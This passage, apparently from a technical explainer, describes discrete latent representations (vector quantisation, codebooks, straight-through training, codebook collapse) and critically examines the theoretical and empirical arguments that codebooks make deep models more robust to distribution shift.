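# Discrete latent representations and out-of-distribution robustness in deep models

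## What is a discrete latent representation, and what is out-of-distribution robustness?

Each layer of a neural network turns its input into a list of numbers, which it passes to the next layer, until the last layer gives an answer. A discrete latent representation is an internal list that can take only finitely many values. Most often, the network produces one by replacing the list it has computed with the closest entry in a small learned table. Out-of-distribution robustness is how well a model keeps its accuracy when the data in use differ from the training data. For instance, a classifier trained on photographs may have to label sketches, or a model of drug activity may have to make predictions for molecules with an unfamiliar skeleton.

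The table has long been used in data compression. It entered deep learning through models that generate images and speech, where the aim was to produce compact codes and good samples. Since about 2021, several groups have reported that it also makes models more accurate on unfamiliar data. It is harder to say how much of that gain comes from the table itself, because researchers often add it along with other changes to the model.

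### From a feature vector to a codeword

The encoder is the part of the network that turns the raw input into feature vectors, which are fixed-length lists of numbers that describe the input or a piece of it. For a picture, it typically produces a grid of vectors, one for each patch. The remaining layers receive only these vectors. In an autoencoder, they form a decoder that is trained to rebuild the input, and in a classifier they produce a label.

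Vector quantisation (VQ) puts one more step between the two halves. The model holds a codebook, a table of K vectors of the same length as the feature vector, and each entry in it is a codeword. For every feature vector z the model measures the distance to all K codewords and passes on the nearest one in place of z:

q(z) = eₖ, where k is the index j that minimises ‖z − eⱼ‖

*Neural Discrete Representation Learning* (van den Oord, Vinyals and Kavukcuoglu, 2017) introduced the standard method for training such a model. Its model, the VQ-VAE, is an autoencoder with a codebook between the encoder and decoder. In one experiment, it reduced colour photographs of 128 × 128 pixels to 32 × 32 grids of codewords from a table of 512. Each codeword takes 9 bits to specify, so a grid needs nearly 43 times fewer bits than the pixels. The reconstructed pictures looked only slightly blurrier than the originals.

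A codeword may have hundreds of coordinates, but the representation records only which codeword was chosen. It therefore carries at most log₂ K bits per feature vector, where K is the number of codewords, as Łańcucki, Marxer and colleagues (2020) note in *Robust Training of Vector Quantized Bottleneck Models*. This makes a codebook an information bottleneck, a restriction on how much a representation can carry about its input. The information that remains can be surprisingly meaningful. Van den Oord and colleagues trained a VQ-VAE to encode raw speech as 25 codewords per second, drawn from a codebook of 128, without giving it any information about the sounds of the language. When they matched each codeword to its most likely phoneme out of 41, the match was right 49.3% of the time, compared with 7.2% for random codes.

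A small example shows the geometry. Take a codebook with three codewords, (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2), and a feature vector that drifts to the right:

| Feature | Squared distance to (0, 0) | Squared distance to (2, 0) | Squared distance to (0, 2) | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0.6, 0.3) | 0.45 | 2.05 | 3.25 | (0, 0) |
| (0.9, 0.3) | 0.90 | 1.30 | 3.70 | (0, 0) |
| (1.1, 0.3) | 1.30 | 0.90 | 4.10 | (2, 0) |

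A codeword's cell is the region of feature space whose points all map to that codeword. Here the cells of (0, 0) and (2, 0) meet on the line where the first coordinate equals 1. Moving the feature's first coordinate from 0.6 to 0.9 leaves the output unchanged, but moving it from 0.9 to 1.1 shifts the output by 2, ten times as far as the feature moved. The hope that a codebook will absorb small disturbances rests on the output being constant within a cell, but a codebook can also enlarge disturbances that cross a boundary.

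### Training through the lookup

Gradient descent adjusts each weight according to how a small change in it would change the loss. The lookup provides no useful gradient, because its output is constant inside a cell, making the derivative zero, and the derivative does not exist at a boundary. The usual workaround is the straight-through estimator, which copies the gradient from the quantiser's output to its input as if the quantiser had left the input unchanged.

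Suppose the encoder produces (0.6, 0.3), so the decoder receives (0, 0), and increasing the first coordinate of the decoder's input would lower the loss. The encoder gets the gradient computed at (0, 0) and increases the first coordinate of its output. The decoder's input stays at (0, 0) until the encoder's first coordinate passes 1, when the lookup switches to (2, 0).

The copied gradient is generally wrong, because it is computed at the codeword, not at the encoder's output. *Variable-rate discrete representation learning* (2021) calls it biased but effective. In *Straightening Out the Straight-Through Estimator*, Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2023) give a condition for when it should work. They compare the gradient with and without quantisation and show that the difference vanishes when the feature equals its codeword. If the later layers are smooth, the difference grows at most in proportion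 to the distance between feature and codeword. The survey *Discrete Tokenization for Multimodal LLMs* (Li, Fu and colleagues, 2025) describes one alternative, the "rotation trick", which rotates and rescales the feature onto its codeword so that the gradient reflects the angle and relative length of the two.

Because the straight-through estimator bypasses the codebook, the task itself never moves a codeword. Van den Oord and colleagues therefore add two terms to the loss:

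loss = task loss + ‖sg[z] − e‖² + β‖z − sg[e]‖²

Here e is the codeword nearest to z, and sg ("stop gradient") marks a quantity that training treats as a constant. The two added terms have the same value, but the first, the codebook loss, moves the codeword towards the feature, while the second, the commitment loss, moves the feature towards the codeword. Without the commitment loss, the encoder's outputs could grow without limit, faster than the codewords could follow. The task loss alone trains the decoder, while the task loss and the commitment loss together train the encoder.

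In the example, with the feature at (0.6, 0.3) and a learning rate of 0.1, one step of the codebook loss moves the codeword from (0, 0) to (0.12, 0.06). Van den Oord and colleagues set β to 0.25, so the commitment loss pulls the feature toward the codeword a quarter as strongly as the codebook loss pulls the codeword toward the feature. They report that values from 0.1 to 2.0 did not change their results. Papers define β differently. Huh and colleagues weight the codebook term by β and the commitment term by 1 − β, so their suggested value of 0.9 gives the commitment term a weight of only 0.1.

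Many implementations replace the codebook loss with a moving average. The best place for a codeword is the mean of the features in its cell, which is also the rule of k-means, the classic clustering algorithm. Training proceeds in small batches, though, so the model keeps a running count N of the features that fall in the cell and a running sum m of those features. After each batch, with n new features in the cell, it computes

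N ← γN + (1 − γ)n

m ← γm + (1 − γ) × (sum of the n features)

e ← m / N

The usual γ is 0.99. If a codeword at (0, 0) has a running count of 10 and the next batch assigns it ten features with mean (0.6, 0.3), the codeword moves to (0.006, 0.003), one hundredth of the way to that mean. Łańcucki and colleagues prove that with a constant count of one, this update is ordinary gradient descent on the codebook loss at a learning rate of (1 − γ)/2, though papers sometimes present it as a different and more stable algorithm. They also prove that the running counts mostly rescale that rate for each codeword.

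### Codebook collapse

A codeword moves only when some feature lands in its cell. If the cell stays empty, the codeword stays fixed while the encoder's outputs drift, and it becomes less likely to be the nearest codeword to any of them. *VP-VAE* (Zhai, Ding and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a self-reinforcing cycle. It ends in codebook collapse, where the model uses a handful of codewords and the rest are dead. The three-codeword table can collapse from the first step if the encoder's outputs all lie between −1 and 1 in both coordinates, because the encoder then uses only (0, 0). Łańcucki and colleagues found the same effect of scale in real models, where nearly all features are assigned to the shortest codeword when the codewords are long relative to the features.

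The usual remedies choose better starting values for the codewords or replace dead ones. *SoundStream* (2021), which introduced a neural audio codec, runs k-means on the first training batch and starts the codewords at the cluster centres. Later, when a codeword's running count falls below 2, it replaces that codeword with a random feature from the current batch. *High-Fidelity Audio Compression with Improved RVQGAN* (2023) uses neither measure. It scales features and codewords to the same length, so the lookup depends only on their direction. Zhai and colleagues train their model without a codebook, disturbing the features about as much as quantisation would, and build the codebook only after training.

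Huh and colleagues compared some of the older remedies for collapse on one task. They put 1,024 codewords into ResNet18, a standard 18-layer image classifier, and trained it on a 100-class subset of ImageNet photographs. When the codewords were initialised randomly, 6.8% of them were active and accuracy was 59.3%. Initialising them from k-means centres raised these figures to 81.4% and 67.0%. Replacing every codeword that had gone unused for 20 training steps raised them to 99.9% and 68.6%, even from a random start. Collapse had therefore lowered this model's accuracy by about nine points on test data with no distribution shift.

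It would be easy to conclude that the more codewords a model uses, the better. But Huh and colleagues also tried running k-means afresh in every epoch, and from the random start this gave 99.0% active codewords and an accuracy of only 62.7%. They blame the repeated upheaval, to which the network can no longer adapt once its learning rate has fallen. The speech recognition results of Łańcucki and colleagues are uneven in a similar way. They measured use by perplexity, roughly the number of codewords in even use:

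| Training method | Perplexity | Phoneme error rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Plain VQ | 16 | 16.9 |
| Normalised features, faster codebook learning | 151 | 13.1 |
| Normalised features, moving average | 61.8 | 10.5 |
| Normalised features, periodic k-means | 393 | 10.4 |
| Normalised features, periodic k-means, faster codebook learning | 574 | 9.8 |
| No codebook | n/a | 11.6 |

The best quantised model beats the one without a codebook, and the plain quantised model is far worse than both. Among the models in between, one that uses 62 codewords does better than one that uses 151. Fang, Mou and colleagues (2026) offer a reason in *A Unified Rate-Distortion Perspective on Vector, Product, and Scalar Quantization*. They prove that, under mild conditions, a codebook with the smallest possible quantisation error (the average squared distance between features and their codewords) uses every codeword.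 But using every codeword does not guarantee the smallest error, because the codewords can still be badly placed.

Collapse matters for the study of robustness because it narrows the bottleneck that an experiment tests. A choice among 1,024 codewords can carry up to 10 bits, but with 6.8% of them active, it can carry about 6. If a paper reports only the nominal size, readers will assume a much wider bottleneck than the one tested.

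### Heads, residuals and two meanings of one name

A single codebook with K codewords can produce only K different outputs, which is few for a rich input. Enlarging the codebook soon becomes impractical. *SoundStream* gives an example in which each slice of sound gets 80 bits, so a single codebook would need 2⁸⁰ entries.

One solution is to cut the feature vector into segments and quantise each separately. Liu, Lamb and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete-Valued Neural Communication*, call the segments discretisation heads. The model uses the same codebook for every head and concatenates the results. With the three codewords above and two heads, the four-dimensional feature (0.6, 0.3, 1.1, 0.3) becomes (0, 0, 2, 0), one of nine possible outputs. In general, L codewords and G heads give Lᴳ possible outputs. The codebook and commitment losses are the same as before, averaged over the heads. If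 each segment has its own codebook, the method is usually called product quantisation.

Residual quantisation keeps the vector whole and quantises it in several rounds. The first round gives a rough match, each later round quantises the remainder from the one before, and the output is the sum of the chosen codewords. For example, the feature (1.1, 0.3) maps to (2, 0), leaving a remainder of (−0.9, 0.3). If a second codebook contains (−1, 0), the sum becomes (1, 0), and the squared error falls from 0.90 to 0.10. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Autoregressive Image Generation using Residual Quantization*, point out that D rounds with K codewords can divide the space into as many as Kᴰ cells. They use one shared codebook for all rounds. *SoundStream* uses a separate codebook for each round, and eight codebooks of 1,024 codewords encode its 80 bits.

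A residual connection around a quantiser adds the original feature back to its codeword, so the output is q(z) + z. *Learning Invariant Molecular Representation in Latent Discrete Space* (2023) uses one in iMoLD, its method for molecules, and calls it "Residual Vector Quantization". *SoundStream* uses the same name for repeated quantisation, which is a different operation. The output of repeated quantisation is still one of finitely many vectors. With a residual connection, the features (0.6, 0.3) and (0.9, 0.3) from the example come out unchanged because their codeword is zero, while (1.1, 0.3) comes out as (3.1, 0.3). The small variation inside a cell therefore gets through, the jump at the boundary remains, and the limit of log₂ K bits no longer holds. The iMoLD paper's reason for the design is that a codebook alone may leave the model too little capacity to fit the data. The connection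 is one form of fusion, which combines quantised and continuous features by adding them or placing them side by side.

The experiments also use two methods related to VQ. Scalar quantisation rounds each coordinate separately. *Finite Scalar Quantization* (Mentzer, Minnen and colleagues, 2023) fixes the permitted values in advance, so there is no learned table that could collapse. For example, three coordinates with three values each give 27 possible vectors. In Gumbel-softmax, the network assigns a probability to each option. The method then adds random noise and sharpens the resulting mixture during training until it is close to a single choice.

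### Kinds of shift

A distribution shift is any difference between the distributions of the training and test data. Test data are in-distribution if they come from the same distribution as the training data, and out-of-distribution otherwise.

For inputs X and labels Y, the joint distribution P(X, Y) is the product of P(X), the distribution of inputs, and P(Y | X), the distribution of labels given an input. In covariate shift, as the iMoLD paper defines it, P(X) changes and P(Y | X) stays the same, while in concept shift P(Y | X) changes and P(X) stays the same. Most image tests of robustness use covariate shifts. For example, blurring a photo of a dog changes the input but not the correct label.

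Researchers more often name a shift by what has happened to the data. Corruption is damage to the input, such as noise, blur or heavy compression. A change of style keeps the same kinds of objects but changes how they look, for example from photographs to cartoons. A new domain is a source of data not seen in training, such as another hospital, camera or family of molecules, and many properties may change at once. Domain generalisation is the task of training a model on several domains and testing it on a new one. Adversarial shift is the extreme case, in which someone chooses or alters the test inputs to make the model fail.

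The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (Mucsányi, Kirchhof and colleagues, 2023) defines spurious correlations as co-occurrences that hold during development but not in deployment. If nearly all cows in the training pictures stand on grass, a model can score well by predicting "cow" from the grass alone. Papers differ on whether to call a shift to cows on beaches covariate shift or concept shift. It is a covariate shift if the input is the whole picture, because the label still depends on the animal in the same way. If the input is only the background, its relation to the label has changed, which looks like concept shift.

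A related problem arises when the test combines familiar features in new ways. A model might be trained on red circles and blue squares, then tested on blue circles. If colour and shape coincide perfectly in training, the data do not determine which of them the label is supposed to follow. Mucsányi and colleagues call such a problem underspecified and argue that no method can solve it without further information, either from a few counterexamples or from an assumption built into the model. A codebook would have to introduce such an assumption to help.

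### Benchmarks and measures

ImageNet, in its common form, is a collection of about 1.28 million labelled training photographs in 1,000 classes. Most image experiments train on it and then test on one or more of these variants:

- ImageNet-C applies 15 types of corruption, such as noise, blur and changes of contrast, at five levels of severity to the standard test photographs.
- ImageNet-R contains renditions of objects from 200 of the classes, among them paintings, cartoons, toys and embroidery.
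- ImageNet-Sketch has about 50 black-and-white sketches for each of the 1,000 classes.
- Stylized-ImageNet repaints ImageNet photographs in the style of random paintings, which destroys texture and keeps shape.
- ImageNet-A collects unaltered photographs that ResNet-50, a standard 50-layer classifier, gets wrong.
- ImageNet-V2 is a fresh test set of 10,000 photographs, gathered by a procedure as close as possible to the original one.
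- ObjectNet shows household objects in deliberately varied rooms, positions and viewing angles; 113 of its 313 classes overlap with ImageNet.

PACS is the standard small test of domain generalisation. It has seven classes in four domains (photos, art paintings, cartoons and sketches). Models are usually trained on three domains and tested on the fourth, for each domain in turn. Difficulty varies by domain, so an average over the four can hide which domains a method helps on. In one set of results that Mucsányi and colleagues reproduce, an ordinary ResNet18 reached 96.28% on photos and 70.59% on sketches. DomainBed combines PACS with several similar datasets, and WILDS collects distribution shifts from practical applications.

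The baseline in nearly all of these comparisons is empirical risk minimisation (ERM), which is ordinary training on the average loss. The most common measure is accuracy on the shifted data. ImageNet-C instead uses the mean corruption error (mCE). For each type of corruption, one adds up the model's error rates over the five severities and divides by the same sum for AlexNet, a 2012 network used as the fixed reference. The mCE is the average of these ratios over the 15 types, as a percentage. Lower is better, and 100 means as bad as AlexNet. A model with higher accuracy on clean images will often have a lower mCE than another model even if corruption lowers both models' accuracy by the same number of points, so mCE is best reported with clean accuracy.

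Average accuracy is a poor measure of robustness to spurious correlations. Suppose a test set has 950 cows on grass, of which a model recognises 98%, and 50 cows on beaches, of which it recognises 40%. Its average accuracy is 95.1%, which hides its reliance on grass. Worst-group accuracy, the accuracy on the subgroup where the model does worst, reveals this reliance because it is only 40%.

All these measures assume that the model was built without using the test data, but in practice this is often untrue. Mucsányi and colleagues discuss a paper on PACS that compared several ways of dropping features during training. Average accuracy rose from 79.94% for the baseline to 82.91% for the best variant, but the researchers chose that variant by its score on the domains it was supposed to generalise to. A codebook adds several settings that could be tuned in the same way, including the number of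 codewords, the number of heads and the weight β. A gain of two or three points means little if these were tuned on the test domain.

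## Why might snapping features to a codebook make a model more robust?

Researchers who report gains from a codebook have proposed five reasons for them:

- Noise absorption: a small disturbance leaves a feature in its cell, so the later layers receive exactly what they would have received without it.
- Smaller capacity: a network that can pass on only a limited set of vectors has less room to memorise accidents of its training data.
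- A smaller gap between domains: photographs and sketches share one set of codewords, so their features may look more alike after quantisation.
- Global structure: if each codeword carries little information, the model has to combine many of them, and it may then learn shapes instead of local textures.
- Reusable symbols: a model that meets a new combination of familiar things may be able to describe it with codewords it already has.

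Theorems support the explanations based on noise absorption, smaller capacity and a smaller domain gap, but none proves that a codebook lowers error on shifted data without some further condition. The explanations based on global structure and reusable symbols are hypotheses about what training produces, so only experiments can confirm or refute them.

### How far a feature can move before its codeword changes

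Let e₁ be the codeword nearest to a feature z, and suppose a disturbance d moves the feature to z + d. The lookup switches to another codeword eⱼ when

‖z + d − eⱼ‖² < ‖z + d − e₁‖²

Expanding both sides cancels ‖d‖² and leaves

‖z − eⱼ‖² − ‖z − e₁‖² < 2d · (eⱼ − e₁)

For a disturbance of a given length, the right-hand side is largest when d points in the direction from e₁ to eⱼ, where it equals 2‖d‖‖eⱼ − e₁‖. The codeword therefore cannot change as long as ‖d‖ is smaller than

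margin(z) = the minimum over j ≠ 1 of (‖z − eⱼ‖² − ‖z − e₁‖²) / (2‖eⱼ − e₁‖)

The margin is the distance from z to the nearest boundary of its cell. In the three-codeword example, the feature (0.6, 0.3) has squared distances of 0.45, 2.05 and 3.25 to the codewords (0, 0), (2, 0) and (0, 2). The other two codewords are each 2 away from (0, 0), so the distances to the two boundaries are (2.05 − 0.45)/4 = 0.4 and (3.25 − 0.45)/4 = 0.7, and the margin is 0.4. The feature (0.9, 0.3) has a margin of 0.1.

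The margin limits how far the feature can move, but noise and blur change the input. The encoder's Lipschitz constant, the largest factor by which it can stretch the distance between two inputs, limits how far a given input change can move the feature. If that factor is 10, the margin of 0.4 guarantees protection only against input changes smaller than 0.04. Doubling the length of all features and codewords doubles the margin, but it also doubles the movement, so it does not make the model more robust.

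Whether the codebook helps on average depends on where the features lie. Suppose they are spread evenly along a line with a codeword every 2 units, and a shift moves every feature 0.1 to the right. One feature in 20 crosses a boundary and its output jumps by 2, while the other 19 outputs stay the same. The average movement of the output is 0.1, the same as with no codebook, but the average squared movement is 0.2 instead of 0.01 because the disturbance is concentrated in a few features. If the features instead cluster within 0.5 of their codewords, each is at least 0.5 from the nearest boundary, and the same shift changes no outputs. The commitment loss encourages this clustering, but only for the training data, and features from a new domain may fall anywhere.

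The direction of the disturbance also matters, because the margin describes the worst case. In a space of 256 dimensions, a random disturbance typically has only about a sixteenth of its length along any given direction, so most of it runs parallel to a given boundary. Random sensor noise is therefore much easier to absorb than a disturbance designed to reach the boundary. A change from photographs to sketches may also be hard to absorb, because it can push many features a long way in the same direction.

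Most models quantise many features per input. If an image has 196 patches and each has an independent 2% chance of changing its codeword, about four codewords change per image, and only about one image in 50 keeps all its codewords. The later layers must still handle a few wrong codewords. Liu and colleagues ran a small numerical test of a more favourable case, in which the correct output is always the same vector and is therefore easy for a codeword to represent. They trained an attention layer, which forms a weighted average of several vectors, to pick out one fixed random vector. Quantising the layer's output made it more robust to unfamiliar distractor vectors.

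Träuble, Goyal and colleagues (2022), in *Discrete Key-Value Bottleneck*, prove a version of the noise argument that does cover shifted inputs. Their model stores two vectors for each codebook entry: a key, which it uses for the lookup, and a value, which it passes on. A pretrained encoder produces a feature, random projections turn it into several shorter heads, and each head fetches the value belonging to its nearest key. After an initial stage the keys stay fixed, and training on the task can adjust the values alone. The theorem bounds the expected loss on shifted inputs by the sum of

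- the average loss on the training data,
- a term that shrinks as the number of training examples grows,
- a shift term, which averages the change in loss when a shifted input replaces the original, with each cell and label weighted by its share of the training data, and
- for models without the codebook only, a penalty for the richness of the class of models.

If the shift never moves an input out of its cell, the model gives the same answer before and after, and the shift term is zero. Without a codebook, the shift term is generally positive. This is the margin argument again, and it has the same weakness. Once inputs start to cross cell boundaries, the theorem does not guarantee a smaller shift term than a continuous model's. The remaining terms are not fully comparable either, because the theorem does not specify how one of its constants depends on the number of keys.

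The condition is easy to check by corrupting test images and counting how many of their codewords change. Noise absorption is a plausible explanation for a gain if most codewords stay the same under a corruption that harms a continuous model. If most of them change and accuracy still improves, something else must be responsible. Träuble and colleagues instead test whether the model avoids forgetting old classes when the training data arrive one group of classes at a time.

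### Fewer possible messages

A network that fits its training examples too closely will do worse on new ones. According to the capacity argument, a codebook reduces this overfitting by limiting what the later layers can fit. Liu and colleagues support this with two theorems, one with quantisation and one without. Both bound the difference between a function's average over n training examples and its true average over the whole distribution. This can be any function of the feature, such as the loss that the later layers produce from it. Let α be the largest absolute value the function can take and δ the accepted probability that the bound fails.

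With G heads and L codewords, each of the Lᴳ possible outputs has its own cell. For every cell, the difference between the two averages that comes from features in that cell is at most

α √((G ln L + ln(2/δ)) / 2n)

Without quantisation, the theorem divides the feature space into small balls. For every ball, the corresponding difference is at most of the order of

α √((m ln(4√(nm)) + ln(2/δ)) / 2n) + ςR/√n

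Here m is the number of coordinates in the feature and R is the maximum length of a feature. The factor ς is the quantity's Lipschitz constant inside the ball, multiplied by the share of training examples that fall there.

Both differences come from how the proofs bound the error. After quantisation, the quantity has the same value throughout a cell, so the only possible error is in estimating how often features land there. Hoeffding's inequality, which limits how far an observed frequency can differ from the true probability, bounds that error for one cell. Making the bound hold for all Lᴳ cells at once adds the logarithm of their number, G ln L. A continuous feature space needs up to (4√(nm))ᵐ balls, so the logarithm becomes m ln(4√(nm)). The quantity can also vary inside a ball, so the bound needs a Lipschitz term.

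Liu and colleagues illustrate the difference with G = 15, L = 30 and m of about 100,000. G ln L is then 51, and with n = 10,000 examples, α = 1 and δ = 0.05, the bound with quantisation is about 0.05. Without quantisation, m ln(4√(nm)) is about 1.17 million, and the bound is above 7 even before the Lipschitz term is added. If the quantity is a loss between 0 and 1, the two averages cannot differ by more than 1, so a bound above 7 gives no information.

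The codebook's apparently large advantage here does not concern distribution shift. Both theorems assume that all examples come independently from one distribution, and the true average in each is taken over that same distribution, so they would hold even for a codebook that failed on every new domain. The disappearance of the Lipschitz term is also weaker evidence of noise robustness than it seems. The term disappears because the output is constant within a cell, but that does not limit how much the output changes when noise moves a feature into the next cell.

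Even for data without a shift, the comparison flatters the codebook, because each bound covers one cell at a time. With these settings there are 30¹⁵ cells, or about 1.4 × 10²², and 10,000 examples can occupy at most 10,000 of them. An error of 0.05 in a single cell is tiny for a whole model but enormous for a cell that almost never occurs. In an appendix, Liu and colleagues also bound the error of the whole model. There Lᴳ itself replaces its logarithm, and for a fixed encoder and codebook the main term is

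√(4Lᴳ ln 2 / n)

times the largest possible loss. With the same numbers this comes to about 2 billion. The corresponding figure for the continuous model has more than 150,000 digits, so the codebook still has the smaller bound, but neither bound tells us anything about a real model. The continuous figure also treats the features as if they could fill all 100,000 dimensions. As Liu and colleagues acknowledge, features that occupy a lower-dimensional surface would allow a smaller bound.

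*Task-Driven Discrete Representation Learning* (Vuong, 2025) treats codebook capacity as a trade-off. With unlimited data, adding a codeword never raises the lowest achievable loss, which approaches zero as the codebook grows. With N training examples, however, the bound on part of the gap between training and true loss grows in proportion to the number of codewords M and shrinks as 1/√N. Doubling the codebook therefore requires four times as many examples to keep the same bound.

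Vuong tested this with an agent that navigated a 10 × 10 grid using noisy images of its position. When the image encoder was trained on 3,000 or 10,000 samples, the agent did better with a codebook than with continuous features. With enough data, continuous features worked better. This is good evidence that limited capacity helps when data are scarce, but the theory again assumes that training and test data share a distribution.

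A codebook limits how many bits the encoder can keep, which could help under a distribution shift if the discarded information is what changes between domains. But the limit does not determine which information the encoder keeps, and training favours whatever lowers the training loss. Whether a cow stands on grass takes a single bit to record, so even a very small codebook can keep it if it predicts the label well in training.

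Vuong also varied the codebook size on PACS. The codewords in this experiment marked groups of images within each class, which the training procedure then aligned across domains. The main classifier still used continuous features. Average accuracy was 88.2% with 28 codewords, 88.7% with 56 or 112, and 88.4% with 224. A peak in the middle is consistent with a capacity trade-off, but the largest difference is half a point, and the reported variation between runs on sketches reached 1.8 points.

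### Does a codebook bring two domains closer together?

Long, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Domain Generalization via Discrete Codebook Learning*, offer a theorem that deals directly with two different distributions. Let P and Q be the densities of a continuous feature in two domains, and let F be a family of functions of that feature. Their measure of the gap is

W(P, Q) = the largest value over f in F of ∫ |P(x)f(x) − Q(x)f(x)| dx

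They divide the feature's range into equal intervals and replace every value by the midpoint of its interval. If P_d and Q_d are the resulting distributions, the theorem states that

W(P, Q) ≥ W(P_d, Q_d)

The proof considers each interval separately. Let C be the largest absolute value that a function in F can take. Before quantisation, an interval contributes C times the integral of |P − Q| over it. Quantisation moves all the probability in the interval to its midpoint, so the contribution becomes C times the absolute difference between the total probabilities that P and Q put there. This cannot exceed the original contribution, because positive and negative differences within the interval now cancel. For example, suppose P puts probability 0.3 in the left half of an interval and 0.1 in the right half, while Q does the reverse. If each density is constant within each half, the contribution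 falls from 0.4C to zero.

W behaves like total variation, although Long and colleagues call it the type-1 Wasserstein distance. *On Integral Probability Metrics, φ-Divergences and Binary Classification* (Sriperumbudur, Fukumizu and colleagues, 2009) gives the standard definitions of both distances. Each is the largest difference between a function's average under P and its average under Q, taken over a family of functions. The family is all functions with values between −1 and 1 for total variation, and all functions with a Lipschitz constant of at most 1 for the Wasserstein distance. The Wasserstein distance can also be read as the least work needed to move one distribution onto the other, where work is the amount of probability times the distance it travels.

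Total variation does not depend on that distance. Neither does W, because the absolute value inside the integral reduces it to C times ∫|P − Q|. Using the standard Wasserstein family would not fix this, because that family contains constant functions of any size, which would make W infinite for any two different distributions.

The difference matters because the theorem is false for the standard Wasserstein distance. If all of P is at 0.99, all of Q is at 1.01, and the intervals have length 1, the two distributions start 0.02 apart. Quantisation moves 0.99 to 0.5 and 1.01 to 1.5, which increases the distance 50-fold, to 1.0. Total variation stays at its maximum. The standard Wasserstein distance can also fall. Point masses at 0.01 and 0.99 start 0.98 apart, and quantisation moves both to 0.5. Quantisation can therefore move two domains together or apart, depending on where the interval boundaries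 are.

In these models, the later layers read each codeword as a vector, so it matters how far apart two codewords are. Total variation would be the natural measure if those layers treated codewords as bare labels, since *Optimal Bounds between f-Divergences and Integral Probability Metrics* (2020) notes that the two distances coincide on a discrete space where all distinct points are equally far apart. The continuous features from which the comparison starts do not form a discrete space in any case.

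If one accepts total variation as the measure, the theorem holds but is too general to explain why a codebook would help. It holds for any way of merging values, including a codebook with one codeword, which makes all domains identical by erasing all information. It also holds without a codebook, because applying the same function to both domains, such as an ordinary continuous layer, cannot increase the total variation between them.

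### Why a smaller gap may not mean a lower error

To get from a smaller gap to better accuracy, Long and colleagues appeal to a standard result in domain adaptation, the study of how to transfer a model from a source domain with labels to a target domain. Zhao, Tachet des Combes and colleagues (2019), in *On Learning Invariant Representation for Domain Adaptation*, set the result out and explain how it can mislead. Leaving aside a term for the limited number of samples, it has the form

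target error ≤ source error + domain gap + λ*

The gap compares how much probability the two domains give to any region where two permitted classifiers disagree. The last term, λ*, is the lowest sum of source and target error that any single permitted classifier can reach. Long and colleagues reason that quantisation reduces the gap and therefore lowers the upper bound on target error. The bound falls only if the source error and λ* do not together rise enough to offset the smaller gap.

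With a single codeword, the gap between the domains is zero, but the classifier has to give every input the same answer. This failure would be visible during training because the model would also do badly on the source domain. Zhao and colleagues construct a case in which nothing looks wrong during training. The source inputs are spread evenly between −1 and 0, with label 1 above −½. The target inputs are spread evenly between 1 and 2, with label 1 below 1½. A classifier that answers 1 between −½ and 1½ is right everywhere. Adding 1 to every source input and subtracting 1 from every target input spreads both domains evenly between 0 and 1, so the gap is zero. But label 1 now belongs to the upper half in the source and to the lower half in the target. Any answer at a given point is therefore right in one domain and wrong in the other. The two error rates always add up to 1, so a model that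 is perfect on the source is wrong on every target input.

A codebook can give two domains the same distribution over codewords while grouping different classes together. Suppose photographs of horses and sketches of dogs map to one codeword, while photographs of dogs and sketches of horses map to another. If all four groups are equally common, photographs and sketches have identical distributions over the codewords. But a classifier that uses the codewords and labels every photograph correctly will mislabel every sketch.

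Matching the domains exactly is also harmful when the classes are not equally common in both. Say half the source images and 80% of the target images show dogs. If the codewords have the same distribution in both domains, any classifier that uses only the codewords must label the same fraction of images "dog" in each, so its error rates on the two domains add up to at least 30 percentage points. Zhao and colleagues prove a general lower bound of this kind for any method that makes the domains look alike.

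*Support and Invertibility in Domain-Invariant Representations* (2019) points out that high-dimensional features often contain information that separates the domains but is irrelevant to the label. The texture of paper in a scanned sketch would be an example. A codebook that merges features differing only in this way can help, because it reduces the gap between domains without raising λ*. The paper also warns that a learned representation may still predict the label better on the source than on the target, and that success in domain adaptation often depends entirely on assumptions about things we cannot observe.

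Newer theory separates the two kinds of shift more cleanly, but the argument still fails. Chen and Xia (2026), in *General Quantification of Covariate and Concept Shifts*, match source points with nearby target points using a form of optimal transport, the idea behind the Wasserstein distance. They define covariate shift as the average distance between matched points, and concept shift as the average difference between their label distributions. Their bound on target error adds both shifts to the source error, with the covariate shift multiplied by the predictor's Lipschitz constant.

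One can apply this bound before or after the quantiser, but neither choice automatically gives an improvement. Before the quantiser, the predictor includes the codebook lookup, which jumps at every boundary and so generally has no finite Lipschitz constant. After the quantiser, the predictor acts on finitely many points and has a finite Lipschitz constant, but the distance between the domains may have grown, as it does for the point masses at 0.99 and 1.01.

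A codebook can give two domains features in common even when their inputs differ. Chen and Xia show that earlier definitions of concept shift do not work when one domain contains inputs that never occur in the other. If the source data are sketches and no photograph resembles any of them, the source data do not determine what label a photograph would have had. But if both domains use the same codeword, a researcher with some labelled target data can check whether it goes with the same class in each. This would test the domain-gap argument much better than measuring the size of the gap. Plots by Long and colleagues show source and target features overlapping more after quantisation, but overlap alone does not show whether the alignment is useful or resembles the example with horses and dogs.

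Vuong splits the error into two parts, which leads to the same test. The first part is the error that remains even if every input gets the codeword that best suits its label. The second part arises because the nearest codeword in feature space is not always that one. A classifier normally has at least one codeword that leads to each class, so the first part is close to zero for any domain with the same classes. Nearly all the error on a new domain therefore comes from features that are nearest to the wrong codeword.

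### Tokens that carry little information

One argument, which applies mainly to vision transformers, is that a codebook pushes a model to learn the global structure of an image. These models cut an image into patches, turn each patch into a vector called a token, and use attention to combine the tokens. Mao, Jiang and colleagues (2021), in *Discrete Representations Strengthen Vision Transformer Robustness*, suggest that ordinary tokens carry too much local detail. The model can lower its training loss by recognising textures in single patches, without learning much about how the patches fit together. A discrete token holds less detail, so the model has to rely more on how the patches are arranged. Shape tends to survive a change from photograph to drawing better than texture does, so the model should become more robust.

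A 16 × 16 pixel colour patch takes 6,144 bits to store at 8 bits per value, while a choice among 1,024 codewords carries at most 10 bits. When Mao and colleagues rebuilt images from their codewords, the overall shapes survived, but the fine texture came from the decoder rather than the original images. This supports the premise that the codewords drop local detail.

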